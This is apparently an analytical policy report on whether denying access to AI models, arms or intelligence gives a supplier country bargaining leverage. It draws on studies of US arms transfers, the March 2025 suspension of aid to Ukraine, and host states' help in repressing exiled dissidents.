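Together, these estimates suggest that a recipient could replace its lost level of ability within about three to seven months. The half-year in the worked example is towards the upper end of that range. Moving software, staff and data to a new model also takes time, but an organisation can do much of that while it waits.

It also needs hardware. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding one copy in memory takes about 38 Nvidia H100 chips, and serving a whole government takes many more. For a country short of chips, T could be much longer.

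V is harder to estimate, since no benchmark measures what a model is worth to a country. It is probably small for everyday work, where the best alternative to American models may be no worse. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's commercial success. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

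Defending computer networks is different because a model's value there comes from keeping defenders ahead of attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Attackers can use open-weight models too. A central bank that has only those models gets no head start, so losing the American model's lead of four to seven months could mean losing most of that model's value to the bank.

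If American models bring a country $2 billion a year and open-weight models could supply nine-tenths of that, V is only $0.2 billion. With T at half a year and the earlier values of p and q, the country would concede no more than $50 million. A supplier might get a small favour for that sum, but hardly a change of alliance. The nine-tenths figure is an assumption, but the calculation shows how quickly a decent substitute reduces leverage.

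The calculation may understate the recipient's loss. After half a year the recipient has caught up with the models it lost, but not with those American companies have released since. If the cut-off lasts, it stays several months behind for as long as American models keep their lead. A loss of $0.2 billion a year over five years comes to $1 billion, and the most the recipient would concede rises back to $0.5 billion. How much it would concede therefore depends heavily on whether it expects the cut-off to be short or permanent.

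It depends even more on what happens to the gap. The Carnegie and Stanford workshop considered one future in which a few frontier companies pull far ahead and another in which open models remain good enough for most purposes. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI which speeds up its own development could leave other countries permanently behind. The first signs of such a speed-up would raise V for every recipient at once. Judging by the evidence from 2026, though, the gap in general ability has stayed at a few months while the models on both sides have improved enormously.

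### Private companies and foreign revenue

Private companies own the AI models that Washington might threaten to withhold, whereas a government that sells fighter aircraft usually controls the whole sale. American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review, while the Pentagon's contracts with four leading developers were worth up to $200 million each. Investors hoped for worldwide sales, and the companies lose a market whenever Washington cuts off a country.

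A cut-off would lose American developers revenue, which lowers p, the chance that Washington carries out a threat. The companies can lobby against a cut-off, and officials may worry that lost revenue will slow the development of the next generation of models. The effect depends on the size of the customer. Cutting off a country of two million people would barely reduce OpenAI's revenue, but European governments know that cutting off the European Union would hurt every major American developer.

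Private ownership also lowers q, because the recipient depends on both Washington and the company. A government could meet every American demand and the company could still refuse to supply it. Even Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic before the model's launch. If the chance that Washington keeps its promise is 0.9, the chance that the company cooperates is 0.8, and the two are independent, q is only 0.72. In the original example, the most the recipient would concede falls from $0.5 billion to $0.32 billion.

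Companies can also make their own demands. Segal suggests they could cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or content moderation. A small country might then face a threat that did not come from the US government, and concessions to Washington would not settle the dispute.

The companies still cannot simply refuse their government, and Anthropic obeyed the June directive within hours. But the government also depends on the companies. Segal notes that when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. Washington also cannot make foreigners keep buying, although it can order a company to stop serving them. Chicago Policy Review expects American leverage to last only while the capability gap makes access valuable and allies find the terms credible enough to stay. Foreign sales help pay to maintain that gap,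 so routine cut-offs would reduce V as well as q.

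## Do arms supplies change what recipient governments do?

Governments that export weapons often claim that sales give them influence over the buyers. That influence should be easiest to find among customers of the United States, which made 42% of the world's major arms exports in 2021–25, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade. Studies going back to at least the early 1990s suggest that recipients sometimes give in to a specific demand, but don't generally become more cooperative as they receive more American weapons.

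### Specific demands and general cooperation

*Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) comes closest to testing whether arms work as a bargaining chip. It covers 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to change a recipient's conduct. Sislin classed each attempt as a success or a failure, then used logit analysis to estimate how much each of sixteen factors raised or lowered the odds of success.

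American attempts to influence arms recipients were more likely to succeed when the United States promised or gave rewards, when it sought a change in the recipient's foreign policy, when it supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms, and when the recipient had a civilian government. They also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

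The finding about rewards fits Pauly's argument that a target must expect better treatment if it complies. But it may also reflect how officials chose between rewards and threats. If Washington offers rewards for things a government is almost ready to do and saves threats for the hard cases, threats will fail more often even if they are just as persuasive as rewards.

A supplier may also restrain a recipient without asking for anything. A government that buys most of its weapons from one country knows that its supplier could stop shipments in a crisis, so it may be slower to start one. *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (Kinsella 1998) tested this idea on nine states with long-running rivalries during the Cold War, using data on each state over time. The model multiplied arms imports by dependence on a few suppliers, so that the same shipment could affect a dependent state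 differently from a less dependent one.

For some of the nine states, higher arms imports were associated with a more hostile foreign policy, and dependence on a supplier weakened that association. Realistic changes in imports and dependence moved the level of conflict by 5% to 25% of its average. This effect is meaningful, but these states had unusual reason to fear running out of ammunition. It is also evidence of restraint rather than obedience, since a cautious state may still refuse everything its supplier asks for.

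Evidence on overall cooperation is less encouraging for suppliers. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) found that, with limited exceptions, more American military aid reduced recipients' cooperation with the United States between 1990 and 2004. The study measured cooperation with events data, which record governments' friendly and hostile acts towards one another, and controlled for how far each government's preferences already matched Washington's. Recipients as a group also cooperated less than governments that got no military aid, according to *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Scholars Strategy Network's summary of the study for general readers.

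Washington did not punish recipients for becoming less cooperative. Their aid often rose, while aid to recipients that became more cooperative tended to fall. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, starts from the same negative correlation between cooperation and military aid with conditions attached, and proposes a new explanation for what it calls an "apparent failure".

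These studies concern aid, and a government that pays for its weapons might behave differently. Raab (2024), in *Explaining Voting Behaviour in the United Nations General Assembly*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether a country that got a larger share of its arms from the United States, Russia, France, Germany or China, whether sold or given, then voted more like that supplier at the UN. Raab measured this by the distance between the two countries on a scale that researchers estimate from voting records. Raab compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the influence of lasting differences such as geography and colonial history.

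The data run from 1992 to 2020, but the fullest models, with 162 importers, stop in 2012 because some of the alliance and trade data end there. In those models, only Russian arms had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. Raising Russia's share of a country's arms imports by 23 percentage points, a typical variation, reduced the distance between that country's voting and Russia's by 0.03. The distance between France and Germany, which are close allies, was 0.35 in 2015. When Raab added the years after 2012, the Russian effect was no longer significant.

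When a country went from importing none of its arms from the United States to importing all of them, the estimated effect on its UN votes was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.03. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the change would be only about 0.06, roughly a sixth of the distance between France and Germany. These results make a large average effect on UN votes unlikely.

### Why the results differ

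Part of the disagreement is about what counts as influence. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Roughly, bargaining power is the ability to get a particular concession, structural power is the ability to limit a recipient's choices, and hegemonic power is the ability to shape what its leaders want. Sislin's data are about bargaining, while the restraint Kinsella describes is closer to structural power. A supplier could have either kind of power without changing how the recipient votes at the UN.

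The General Assembly also votes on many resolutions that Washington cares little about. Research on American development aid, which Raab reviews, found a link between aid and voting when it counted only the resolutions the State Department had classed as important. A government might also do its supplier one valuable favour, such as helping to silence an exile, without changing how it usually votes.

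Another problem is that suppliers tend to arm governments that already agree with them. Japan would probably side with the United States on most questions even if it bought its aircraft from Sweden, so a simple comparison would credit American aircraft with cooperation that would have happened anyway. *A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* (2018) finds that formal alliances were central to who traded arms after the Second World War but became less important over time. The problem is therefore probably worst for the early Cold War, which is also when the attempts Sislin studied succeeded most. Some purchases may themselves be favours to the supplier, since SIPRI notes that importers buy American arms partly to foster good relations with Washington.

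Sullivan and colleagues control for prior agreement and Raab compares each country with itself, and neither finds that American arms generally increase cooperation. But such comparisons can also understate the effect of aid. If Washington sends extra aid to a government that is becoming less cooperative, aid will rise as cooperation falls, even if the aid slows the fall. Sullivan and colleagues tried to address this by estimating the effect of aid on cooperation and of cooperation on aid at the same time, but their estimates depend on assumptions about what affects one and not the other. Close allies already do most of what Washington wants and have little left to concede, which may be why aid was less likely to increase cooperation among formal allies.

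The most effective threats may leave no record. Suppose an American official privately warns a defence minister that buying Russian missiles would delay an order of American aircraft. The minister drops the plan, and the aircraft arrive on time. A data set would show uninterrupted supply and no dispute. A threat that fails, however, may end in a public suspension that researchers can count.

Research on economic sanctions gives this some support. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* finds that the more aid a state received from the United States, the more likely it was to give in to threatened US sanctions before they took effect. The pattern was stronger when Washington publicly threatened to cut that aid. Aid differs from arms supplies, though, and many private threats must also fail without leaving a record, so nobody knows whether unrecorded successes outnumber unrecorded failures.

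### How a client gains power over its patron

Sullivan and colleagues found that the evidence fitted "reverse leverage" better than the ideas that military aid buys cooperation or that recipients defy Washington to avoid looking like American puppets. Under reverse leverage, a recipient may offer oil, bases, intelligence or troops that the United States would struggle to get elsewhere, while the recipient could more easily find another source of military aid. The amount of aid then reflects how much Washington needs the recipient. Pakistan received billions of dollars during the war in Afghanistan, and many observers believe it passed some of the money to extremist groups.

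*Looking For Leverage*, a dissertation on Ethiopia, Zaire and Uganda, describes how all three client governments used intelligence ties, military bases and joint interventions to seek concessions from Washington.

A client with nothing as useful to withhold can still pressure its patron by complaining. Spindel calls this "loyalty coercion" in *Arms for influence?* (2023). The client says its patron is mistreating a faithful ally, and the patron sends more weapons because it worries about what other allies will think. Spindel uses American archives to trace two attempts.

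In the 1970s the United States wanted relations with mainland China and hoped to wind down its arms sales to Taiwan. Taiwan's leaders kept reminding American officials of their loyalty, which had included offering bases for the Vietnam War. In December 1972, after a year and a half of requests, Washington let Taiwan build F-5E fighter jets. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980. Henry Kissinger said that the United States did not need Taiwan, but he worried about how a sudden reversal would look to other friendly countries.

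Pakistan tried the same approach and failed, although Washington had a greater strategic interest in Pakistan than in Taiwan. Pakistan had openly courted China, so its complaints of betrayal were not very convincing. Two cases can't show how common loyalty coercion is, and sympathy for Taiwan in Congress may explain some of the sales. Still, a supplier that depends on its reputation among allies will find it harder to threaten a loyal ally than a state whose abandonment wouldn't trouble the others.

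Suppliers also seem reluctant to stop selling arms when a change of leader in the recipient country gives them an opportunity. New leaders often change foreign policy, which gives suppliers a reason to hold back until they know more. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) examined arms orders from 1950 to 2022 and found no consistent fall in countries' orders from their existing suppliers after a change of leader, even when a different political group took over or power was concentrated in one ruler.

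Mehrl suggests that suppliers keep selling to build influence over the new leadership. If so, they are preserving the relationship that is supposed to make withholding weapons effective by passing up a chance to withhold them. A simpler possible explanation is that new rulers inherit their predecessors' aircraft and need parts for them.

### Would a refused buyer go elsewhere?

Defenders of arms sales often say that if the United States doesn't sell a weapon, someone else will. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) observes that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that sales bring influence, because buyers who can easily replace American weapons have little to fear from losing them. Many supporters of exporting American AI also make both claims.

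Buyers of advanced weapons have few sellers to choose from. At the end of 2025, American manufacturers had orders for 936 combat aircraft, compared with at least 180 for French manufacturers and 90 for Chinese ones, according to SIPRI figures in Military Times' *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports*. Many large importers also won't buy Chinese arms for political reasons, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

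The Stimson Center used desk research and a few interviews to examine what Pakistan and Turkey did when the United States restricted supplies. The United States repeatedly suspended assistance to Pakistan, notably over its nuclear programme and military coups. Pakistan did not turn to the Soviet Union, the only other country with comparable weapons during the Cold War. Its purchases from China jumped when the United States cut it off, but China was then selling mostly small arms and less advanced equipment. China became a serious alternative only later, and the two countries now produce the JF-17 fighter together.

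Turkey mostly bought from other NATO countries when it could not buy from the United States. The main exception was its purchase of Russia's S-400 air-defence system, which led Washington to expel it from the programme that builds the F-35 fighter. Even then, Turkey asked for American F-16s instead of turning to Russian aircraft. It already had more F-16s than any other foreign operator, and switching to another type would have meant rebuilding its maintenance and supply systems.

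In the longer term, Turkey responded by making more of its own weapons. An American embargo between 1975 and 1978 left its forces badly short of supplies and encouraged the government to invest in a domestic arms industry. Over the following decades, the share of defence equipment it bought abroad fell from 70% to 30%. The claim that someone else will sell was therefore largely wrong for Turkey and Pakistan over a few years, but both came to depend less on Washington over several decades.

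Two countries are a small sample, and the Stimson Center calls for larger studies, though one already existed. *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship* (Johnson 2020, first published online in 2019) used logistic regression to study when importers changed suppliers of major weapons systems between 1955 and 2007. More dependent importers were not consistently more likely to switch, as would be expected if dependence frightened governments. The relationship varied with the type of exporter and the type of weapon, and dependence made no practical difference for self-propelled guns and support helicopters.

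Johnson gives two reasons why a dependent state might stay with its supplier. An exporter that uses supplies as pressure can damage its relationships with other customers, so it has reason to hold back. The dependence may also reflect a partnership that suits both sides. Both reasons make the cost of switching harder to justify, though neither means that the importer is safe from pressure.

Small arms should be the easiest weapons to get from another supplier, because manufacturers all over the world make them. Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2021), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, analysed trade between 9,275 pairs of countries and territories from 1990 to 2017 and found that embargoes reduced the target's imports by 33%. Other sellers therefore did not fully replace the lost supply in the recorded trade, though about two-thirds of that trade continued. Some of the rest may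 have gone through neighbouring countries. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found that imports rise in countries next to an embargoed state at war, which suggests that exporters use them to get around the ban.

A government that cannot replace its weapons may also repress civilians more, which its supplier never intended. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons and violence*, studied arms embargoes between 1989 and 2004 and found support for the idea that weakened governments rely more on repression to deal with threats at home. Access to weapons from other suppliers reduced this effect. Counting only whether the recipient complied or found another seller would miss this harm.

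### The suspension of support for Ukraine in March 2025

Ukraine was far more vulnerable to American pressure than most buyers of American arms. It was the world's largest importer of major arms in 2021–25, according to SIPRI, and it relied on American intelligence to warn of missile attacks and find targets.

On 28 February 2025 President Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance argued on camera with President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office. Trump wanted a quick end to the war with Russia, while Zelenskyy insisted on security guarantees. Zelenskyy left without signing a planned agreement on Ukraine's minerals. On 3 March the White House paused military aid, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later the satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service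 for commercial satellite images.

The US demand was vague at first. A White House official said the government wanted to make sure its aid was contributing to a solution. Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, then said the president would consider lifting the pause if negotiations moved forward and there were steps to build confidence. Zelenskyy had already begun to make concessions on 4 March, when he called the Oval Office meeting regrettable, said he was ready to sign the minerals agreement, and proposed a truce in the air and at sea if Russia would do the same.

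American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 11 March. In a joint statement, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a full 30-day ceasefire, provided that Russia accepted it too. The United States promised in the same statement to restore military aid and intelligence sharing immediately. It had paused arms deliveries for eight days and intelligence sharing for about six.

This case meets all four conditions for a bargaining chip. The danger from the weapons was evidently not why Washington had withheld them, since it restored supply once Ukraine had agreed to stop fighting, while the war was still going on. The demand for a ceasefire therefore went beyond the risk the weapons posed, even though a ceasefire concerns how Ukraine used them.

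The suspension's effect is harder to judge. Ukraine made a real concession by accepting a truce without first getting the guarantees it wanted. But it would give up nothing unless Russia also stopped fighting, and the public quarrel and advice from European leaders were also pushing Zelenskyy to accept. In terms of the bargaining condition, a cut-off would have hurt Ukraine badly, while complying required little of it.

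Washington did not get the ceasefire. President Vladimir Putin attached conditions, and on 18 March he agreed only to a 30-day halt to attacks on energy infrastructure, which each side soon accused the other of breaking. Cutting off Ukraine gave the United States no leverage over Russia and may have given Moscow a reason to wait. During the pause, Russian forces advanced quickly in Russia's Kursk region and retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held there. They had already been threatening the town's supply road, so the pause was probably not the only cause. The United States got the minerals agreement, which it signed with Ukraine on 30 April.

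Suspending intelligence put pressure on Ukraine faster than suspending arms, because its army could fight for some time with weapons it already had but could not stockpile warnings of future missile attacks. A supplier can cut off hosted AI just as abruptly. The suspended satellite-image accounts are a particularly close parallel, because users lost an online service while their own equipment still worked. Losing a hosted model would do most users much less harm, though, because they could move to another within weeks or months, whereas Ukraine had no comparable source of intelligence.

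In October 2026 the Trump administration again warned that it could suspend intelligence sharing, this time unless Ukraine stopped long-range strikes on Russian energy sites (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026, citing CNN). The warning also covered American weapons that European countries were buying for Ukraine, so paying for the weapons did not protect the buyers from this pressure. On 13 October Zelenskyy confirmed the threat about intelligence but said Washington had not acted on it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*, 2026).

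Officials disagree about whether the United States then paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Trump said sharing was continuing, while Zelenskyy said Ukraine had received no warning before an attack with five ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones (Murdoch, 2026, *US continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Trump says amid Russia deal backlash*). On 14 October, Ukrainian officials said the United States appeared to have stopped sharing some key intelligence (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any pause (Euronews, 2026, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*).

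A recipient that gets no warning of a missile attack may be unable to tell whether the supplier withheld the warning or nobody detected the missiles. A provider of hosted AI could create similar doubt by quietly serving a weaker model to one country. The doubt lets a supplier deny that it is punishing an ally, but it also makes the punishment less useful for bargaining, because a government that can't tell when a punishment began will find it hard to tell whether complying has ended it.

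### When conditionality has worked

Turkey is a useful test of how much the demand matters, because it faced several American demands while relying heavily on American aircraft. Congress imposed an arms embargo in 1975 after Turkish troops occupied part of Cyprus, and lifted it in 1978 with the troops still there. Decades later, the prospect of losing the F-35 did not stop Turkey from buying the Russian S-400. But the Stimson Center reported in 2023 that Turkey had refrained from activating it, for fear of further sanctions and of losing Western aircraft sales. Keeping the system inactive was a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing from Cyprus. Pakistan also made narrow concessions to keep its F-16s flying while continuing to defy Washington on larger questions.

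So conditions on arms supplies have worked best when the supplier asked for something limited that the recipient's leaders could survive politically. This probably helps explain Sislin's finding that demands about foreign policy succeed more often, since governments often have more freedom abroad than at home. Georgia, for example, sent 2,000 soldiers to support the American war in Iraq after Washington greatly increased military aid to the country. Georgia also wanted to join NATO, so the aid rewarded a choice its government had its own reasons to make.

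The supply must also be hard to replace when the recipient needs it. Ukraine faced missile attacks every week, whereas a country at peace can spend years looking for another supplier. Other suppliers can increase the pressure by joining in. After Turkey attacked Kurdish groups in northern Syria in 2019, several EU countries suspended arms transfers, which left Turkey with fewer sources of equipment compatible with its NATO systems. Suppliers struggle to coordinate in this way when they compete for the same customers.

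Recipients depend even more on their supplier when the arms come as aid, because if they lose that aid they have to find both another seller and the money to pay. *A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* reports that the superpowers often granted military assistance during the Cold War, but that suppliers increasingly demanded payment from the end of the 1980s. That change may be one reason American attempts to influence recipients succeeded more often in the early decades.

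Finally, the supplier has to be willing to stop supplies and then resume them. American military aid between 1990 and 2004 tended to rise after recipients defied Washington, which suggests that it was often unwilling to cut them off. In March 2025 Washington stopped and resumed aid to Ukraine within eight days, and a single document set out what Ukraine would get for agreeing. When Washington renewed the threat nineteen months later, it made a different demand, and Ukraine now had reason to doubt that this demand would be the last.

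## Do suppliers obtain help in silencing exiled dissidents?

Arms suppliers have found limited, politically safe favours the easiest to obtain from recipient states, and handing over a foreign critic is often such a favour. The critic usually cannot vote in the recipient state, few people there know their name, and their own government may badly want them back.

Transnational repression is researchers' term for a state (the origin state) acting to silence or punish its exiles and diaspora in other countries (host states). A state that supplies weapons or technology could use them to get help from any customer that hosts its critics. Studies find that host states help their trading partners more often. There is less evidence on arms, and some of it points the other way. No government is known to have exchanged AI access for help against an exile.

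### How host states help

An origin state can send its own agents to threaten, kidnap or kill an exile, but this causes a diplomatic row if the host catches them. Using the host's police and immigration officers takes less effort and is safer. These officers can detain the exile, sometimes because the origin state has circulated a notice through Interpol, which lets national police forces share information. They can also deport the exile despite the danger at home. Many of these deportations are unlawful because the international rule of non-refoulement forbids states to return people to a country where they risk torture. Officers can also hand the exile to foreign agents without a proper legal process, a practice called rendition.

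Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counts physical attempts by governments to silence critics abroad, but not online threats. Its latest figures, in *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), show 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 in total since 2014. At least 54 governments have now made such attempts. The two most common methods in 2025 were detention, with 49 incidents, and unlawful deportation, with 48. Both normally require the help of the host country's officials. At least 11 of these cases involved Interpol notices.

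Thailand has hosted more incidents than any other country. In February 2025 it sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them in. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said this helped the country avoid "retaliation from China". In the following months China pledged money for Thai agriculture, vehicle manufacturing and data industries. The minister's remark suggests that Thailand expected China to punish a refusal, which is close to conditionality. But Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite no Chinese demand with terms attached, and the pledges may not have been payment for the men's return.

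Kenya's foreign minister admitted in May 2025 that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Kenya six months earlier. Officials defended the operation by citing the national interest and trade with Uganda. They may also have expected Uganda to return the favour, since Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania have been helping one another track down activists around elections.

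The return of an exile is not, by itself, evidence of a bargain, because some hosts return exiles without any sign of a reward. The United States has deported dozens of Iranian asylum-seekers, including Christian converts and people who had joined protests against the regime. According to an Iranian American legal group, it first let Iranian consular staff visit them in detention to persuade them to leave. Washington was trying to deport more people, some of whom had fled persecution, rather than to please Tehran.

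### Trade, courts and regime type

The best statistical evidence that hosts act on what they stand to gain or lose concerns trade. *Foreign countries are helping autocracies repress exiled dissidents* summarises a study by Cordell and Medhi of 608 cases that Freedom House recorded between 2014 and 2020, involving 31 origin states and 79 hosts. They compared these hosts with countries where no case occurred to find what set them apart, and accounted for refugee flows because a government cannot return exiles it does not have. The comparison covered 33,615 combinations of origin state, host state and year.

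Host states cooperated more with origin states they traded with, and more when their own rule of law was weak. Cordell and Medhi treat trade as a source of leverage for the origin state and weak institutions as an opportunity to use it. A government that depends on Chinese trade has a reason to please Beijing, and it is free to do so by deporting dissidents if its judges cannot stop it. Cambodia, for example, deported 20 Uyghur asylum-seekers to China around the time the two countries signed 14 trade deals. Lebanon, where the rule of law is weak, has helped Turkey pursue journalists and members of the Gülen movement, which the Turkish government regards as an enemy.

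The 608 cases may not all have involved cooperation by the host government. Cordell and Medhi's summary describes them all as cases in which the host cooperated, and says the study excluded assassinations in which it had no part. But the abstract of their journal article calls them "direct physical cases" of repression, and 608 was also Freedom House's total for physical incidents of every kind.

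Trade figures also cannot show why a minister signed a deportation order. Countries that trade heavily tend to have more travel between them and closer contact between their police forces, and either could produce more cases without any pressure. The link with trade and remarks like the Thai minister's make bargains plausible, but the study does not directly document one.

*Five Questions on Transnational Repression* (Michaelsen, 2024) discusses a study by Michaelsen and Kris Ruijgrok, which found that authoritarian hosts were more likely than democracies to cooperate with origin states. Exiles are generally safer in democracies, but origin states that cannot get the host's help there sometimes attack without it. Activists, journalists and former insiders were more likely to face a direct physical attack in liberal democracies than under any other type of government, perhaps because they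 can do more damage to the regime at home from there.

Michaelsen and Ruijgrok also found more cooperation among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. China has used the group's joint intelligence structures to find Uyghurs abroad. In Southeast Asia, cooperation looked more like an exchange of favours. Between 2016 and 2019, five prominent Thai dissidents disappeared in Laos, and a Lao activist disappeared in Bangkok. These cases appear in the data as direct attacks, but Michaelsen suspects that the two countries' authorities had an understanding. If so, each government returned the same kind of help it received, and neither needed to offer weapons or trade.

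All of these studies rely on incidents reported by journalists or human-rights groups, who find a smaller share of them in countries without a free press. The gap between autocracies and democracies is therefore probably wider than it appears in the data.

### Do arms supplies have the same effect?

The closest thing to a test is Kopchick's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Sovereigns of Sanctuaries*. Kopchick merged Freedom House's records with a second database of authoritarian governments' actions abroad and examined which pairs of countries had incidents. The main model covers nearly 138,000 combinations of origin state, host state and year.

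Kopchick measures one country's "security dependence" on another by the share of its arms imports that the other country supplies and by the size of those imports relative to its military spending. The index runs from 0 to 1. A similar index measures economic dependence using trade and aid.

Kopchick expected origin states to pursue exiles more often in hosts that depended on them. That was true of economic dependence. When it rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the odds of repression rose by about 27%. Dependence on arms gave a different picture, and the result changed with how the model accounted for the overall size of the two countries' relationship:

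| Version of the model | Host depends on the origin state for arms | Origin state depends on the host for arms |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, which notes only whether the relationship is among the largest quarter | 0.69 (not significant) | 2.16 |
| With the full measure of size | 0.26 | 0.79 (not significant) |
| With no measure of size | 1.20 (not significant) | 4.09 |

These figures are odds ratios for a move from no dependence to complete dependence, so a figure above 1 means higher odds of repression.

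In the main model, it made no clear difference whether the host got its weapons from the origin state, but repression was more likely when the origin state got its weapons from the host. For example, a government that buys its arms from Russia is more likely to pursue its critics in Russia. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe this pattern: Belarus and governments in Central Asia and the Caucasus use their close security ties with Moscow to reach opponents there, with the supplier giving the help. Kopchick suggests that a senior partner may tolerate or assist repression because it accepts that its client has security needs. This resembles the reverse leverage that some US clients have had.

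Part of this result may reflect where exiles live. Big arms exporters such as the United States, France and Germany also attract many refugees. Kopchick's data list the countries that refugees from a given state have probably gone to, but not how many went to each, so the effect of a large diaspora could be mistaken for the effect of an arms relationship.

The result also depends on how size is measured. When Kopchick used the full measure of size, the origin state's dependence stopped being significant and the host's dependence became significant instead. The odds ratio for the host's dependence was 0.26, meaning that hosts armed by the origin state saw less repression, so this does not support the idea that supplying arms secures help. Kopchick prefers the simpler measure because the full one inflates some of the estimates, and the main result returns when the model leaves out size. Arms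 transfers count towards both dependence and size, so the model probably can't separate their effects well.

A later chapter of the dissertation examines what hosts did once an incident had become public. By then Kopchick had coded 308 cases and grouped them into 138 linked incidents in 39 host states. Hosts were complicit in 59% of the incidents, meaning they did at least one of six things, such as detaining or extraditing the exile or letting foreign officials see them. In 40%, hosts acted to protect the exile or confront the origin state, and some of these hosts were also complicit.

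In this smaller sample, hosts that depended on the origin state for arms were more often complicit. The link is weak in Kopchick's first model, significant only by a lenient test, but clearer in two variations. Kopchick gives more attention to a related finding, that hosts with a larger security relationship with the origin state were less likely to protect exiles. Together, these findings are the best available evidence that arms suppliers get help against exiles.

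The estimates are still preliminary. One variation implies that going from no dependence to complete dependence would raise the probability of complicity by 105 percentage points, which is impossible and suggests how little 138 incidents can establish. Kopchick's measure also mixes the host's willingness with the origin state's choice of method. If the police detain an exile at a foreign government's request, the detention counts as both the act of repression and the host's complicity. A supplier might simply ask its customers for help more often than it asks other countries.

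The two chapters may be consistent. Kopchick suggests that dissidents avoid countries with strong security ties to the government they fled, which would keep the number of incidents there low even if the police were eager to help. But none of these studies links a particular delivery of arms to a particular favour, so it is unclear whether supplying weapons secures this kind of help.

Outside governments can also press a host to protect an exile. In Kopchick's cases, hosts were 28 percentage points more likely to protect the exile or confront the origin state when there was such pressure. In 2018, Malaysia was holding 11 escaped Uyghur detainees, and China asked for them. The United States publicly urged Malaysia to let the UN refugee agency see them, and a new prime minister, who was less friendly to Beijing than his predecessor, let them fly to Turkey. But pressure can fail even when it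 comes from a major supplier. Egypt was one of the largest recipients of American military aid, yet it collaborated in Libya's rendition of the opposition figure Mansour Kikhia despite pressure from the Clinton administration.

### Turkey's bargain with Sweden and Finland

Governments rarely write down their bargains over exiles. One exception dates from 2022, when Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine. Every member had to agree, and Turkey objected. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan accused the two countries of sheltering Kurdish militants and wanted them to lift the arms embargoes they had imposed after Turkey's 2019 incursion into Syria, according to The Vibes' *Turkey seeks extraditions from Finland, Sweden under NATO deal*.

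The foreign ministers of Turkey, Finland and Sweden signed a memorandum in Madrid on 28 June 2022. Niinistö (2022) announced that day, in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, that it confirmed Turkey would support inviting Finland and Sweden into NATO. The text published by the Government of Sweden (2022) commits Sweden and Finland to conduct future arms exports "in line with Alliance solidarity". They also agreed to deal with Turkey's pending requests for the deportation or extradition of terrorism suspects, and to set up regular cooperation between the three countries' police and intelligence agencies.

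The signatories soon disagreed about what this meant. Turkey claimed that Sweden had promised to extradite 73 people, according to FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute. Niinistö told reporters that the memorandum set out principles and named no individuals, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that extraditions would follow the European Convention on Extradition, so they would depend on the law as well as on ministers.

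Turkey had asked Sweden and Finland for more than 30 extraditions by late August, including those of journalists and publishers, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Turkey's justice minister complained that extraditing people for ordinary crimes would not satisfy the country's demand. That month, officials from the three countries, including their intelligence services, met in Finland to discuss how to carry out the agreement. In December, Sweden's Supreme Court blocked the extradition of Bülent Keneş, an exiled Turkish journalist.

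An extradition request is not in itself repression, and some of the people on Turkey's lists may have been involved in violence. But calling critics terrorists is also useful to governments that want to silence them. Origin states accused their targets of terrorism or religious extremism in 42% of the incidents Kopchick studied, and host states were 29 percentage points more likely to be complicit in those cases.

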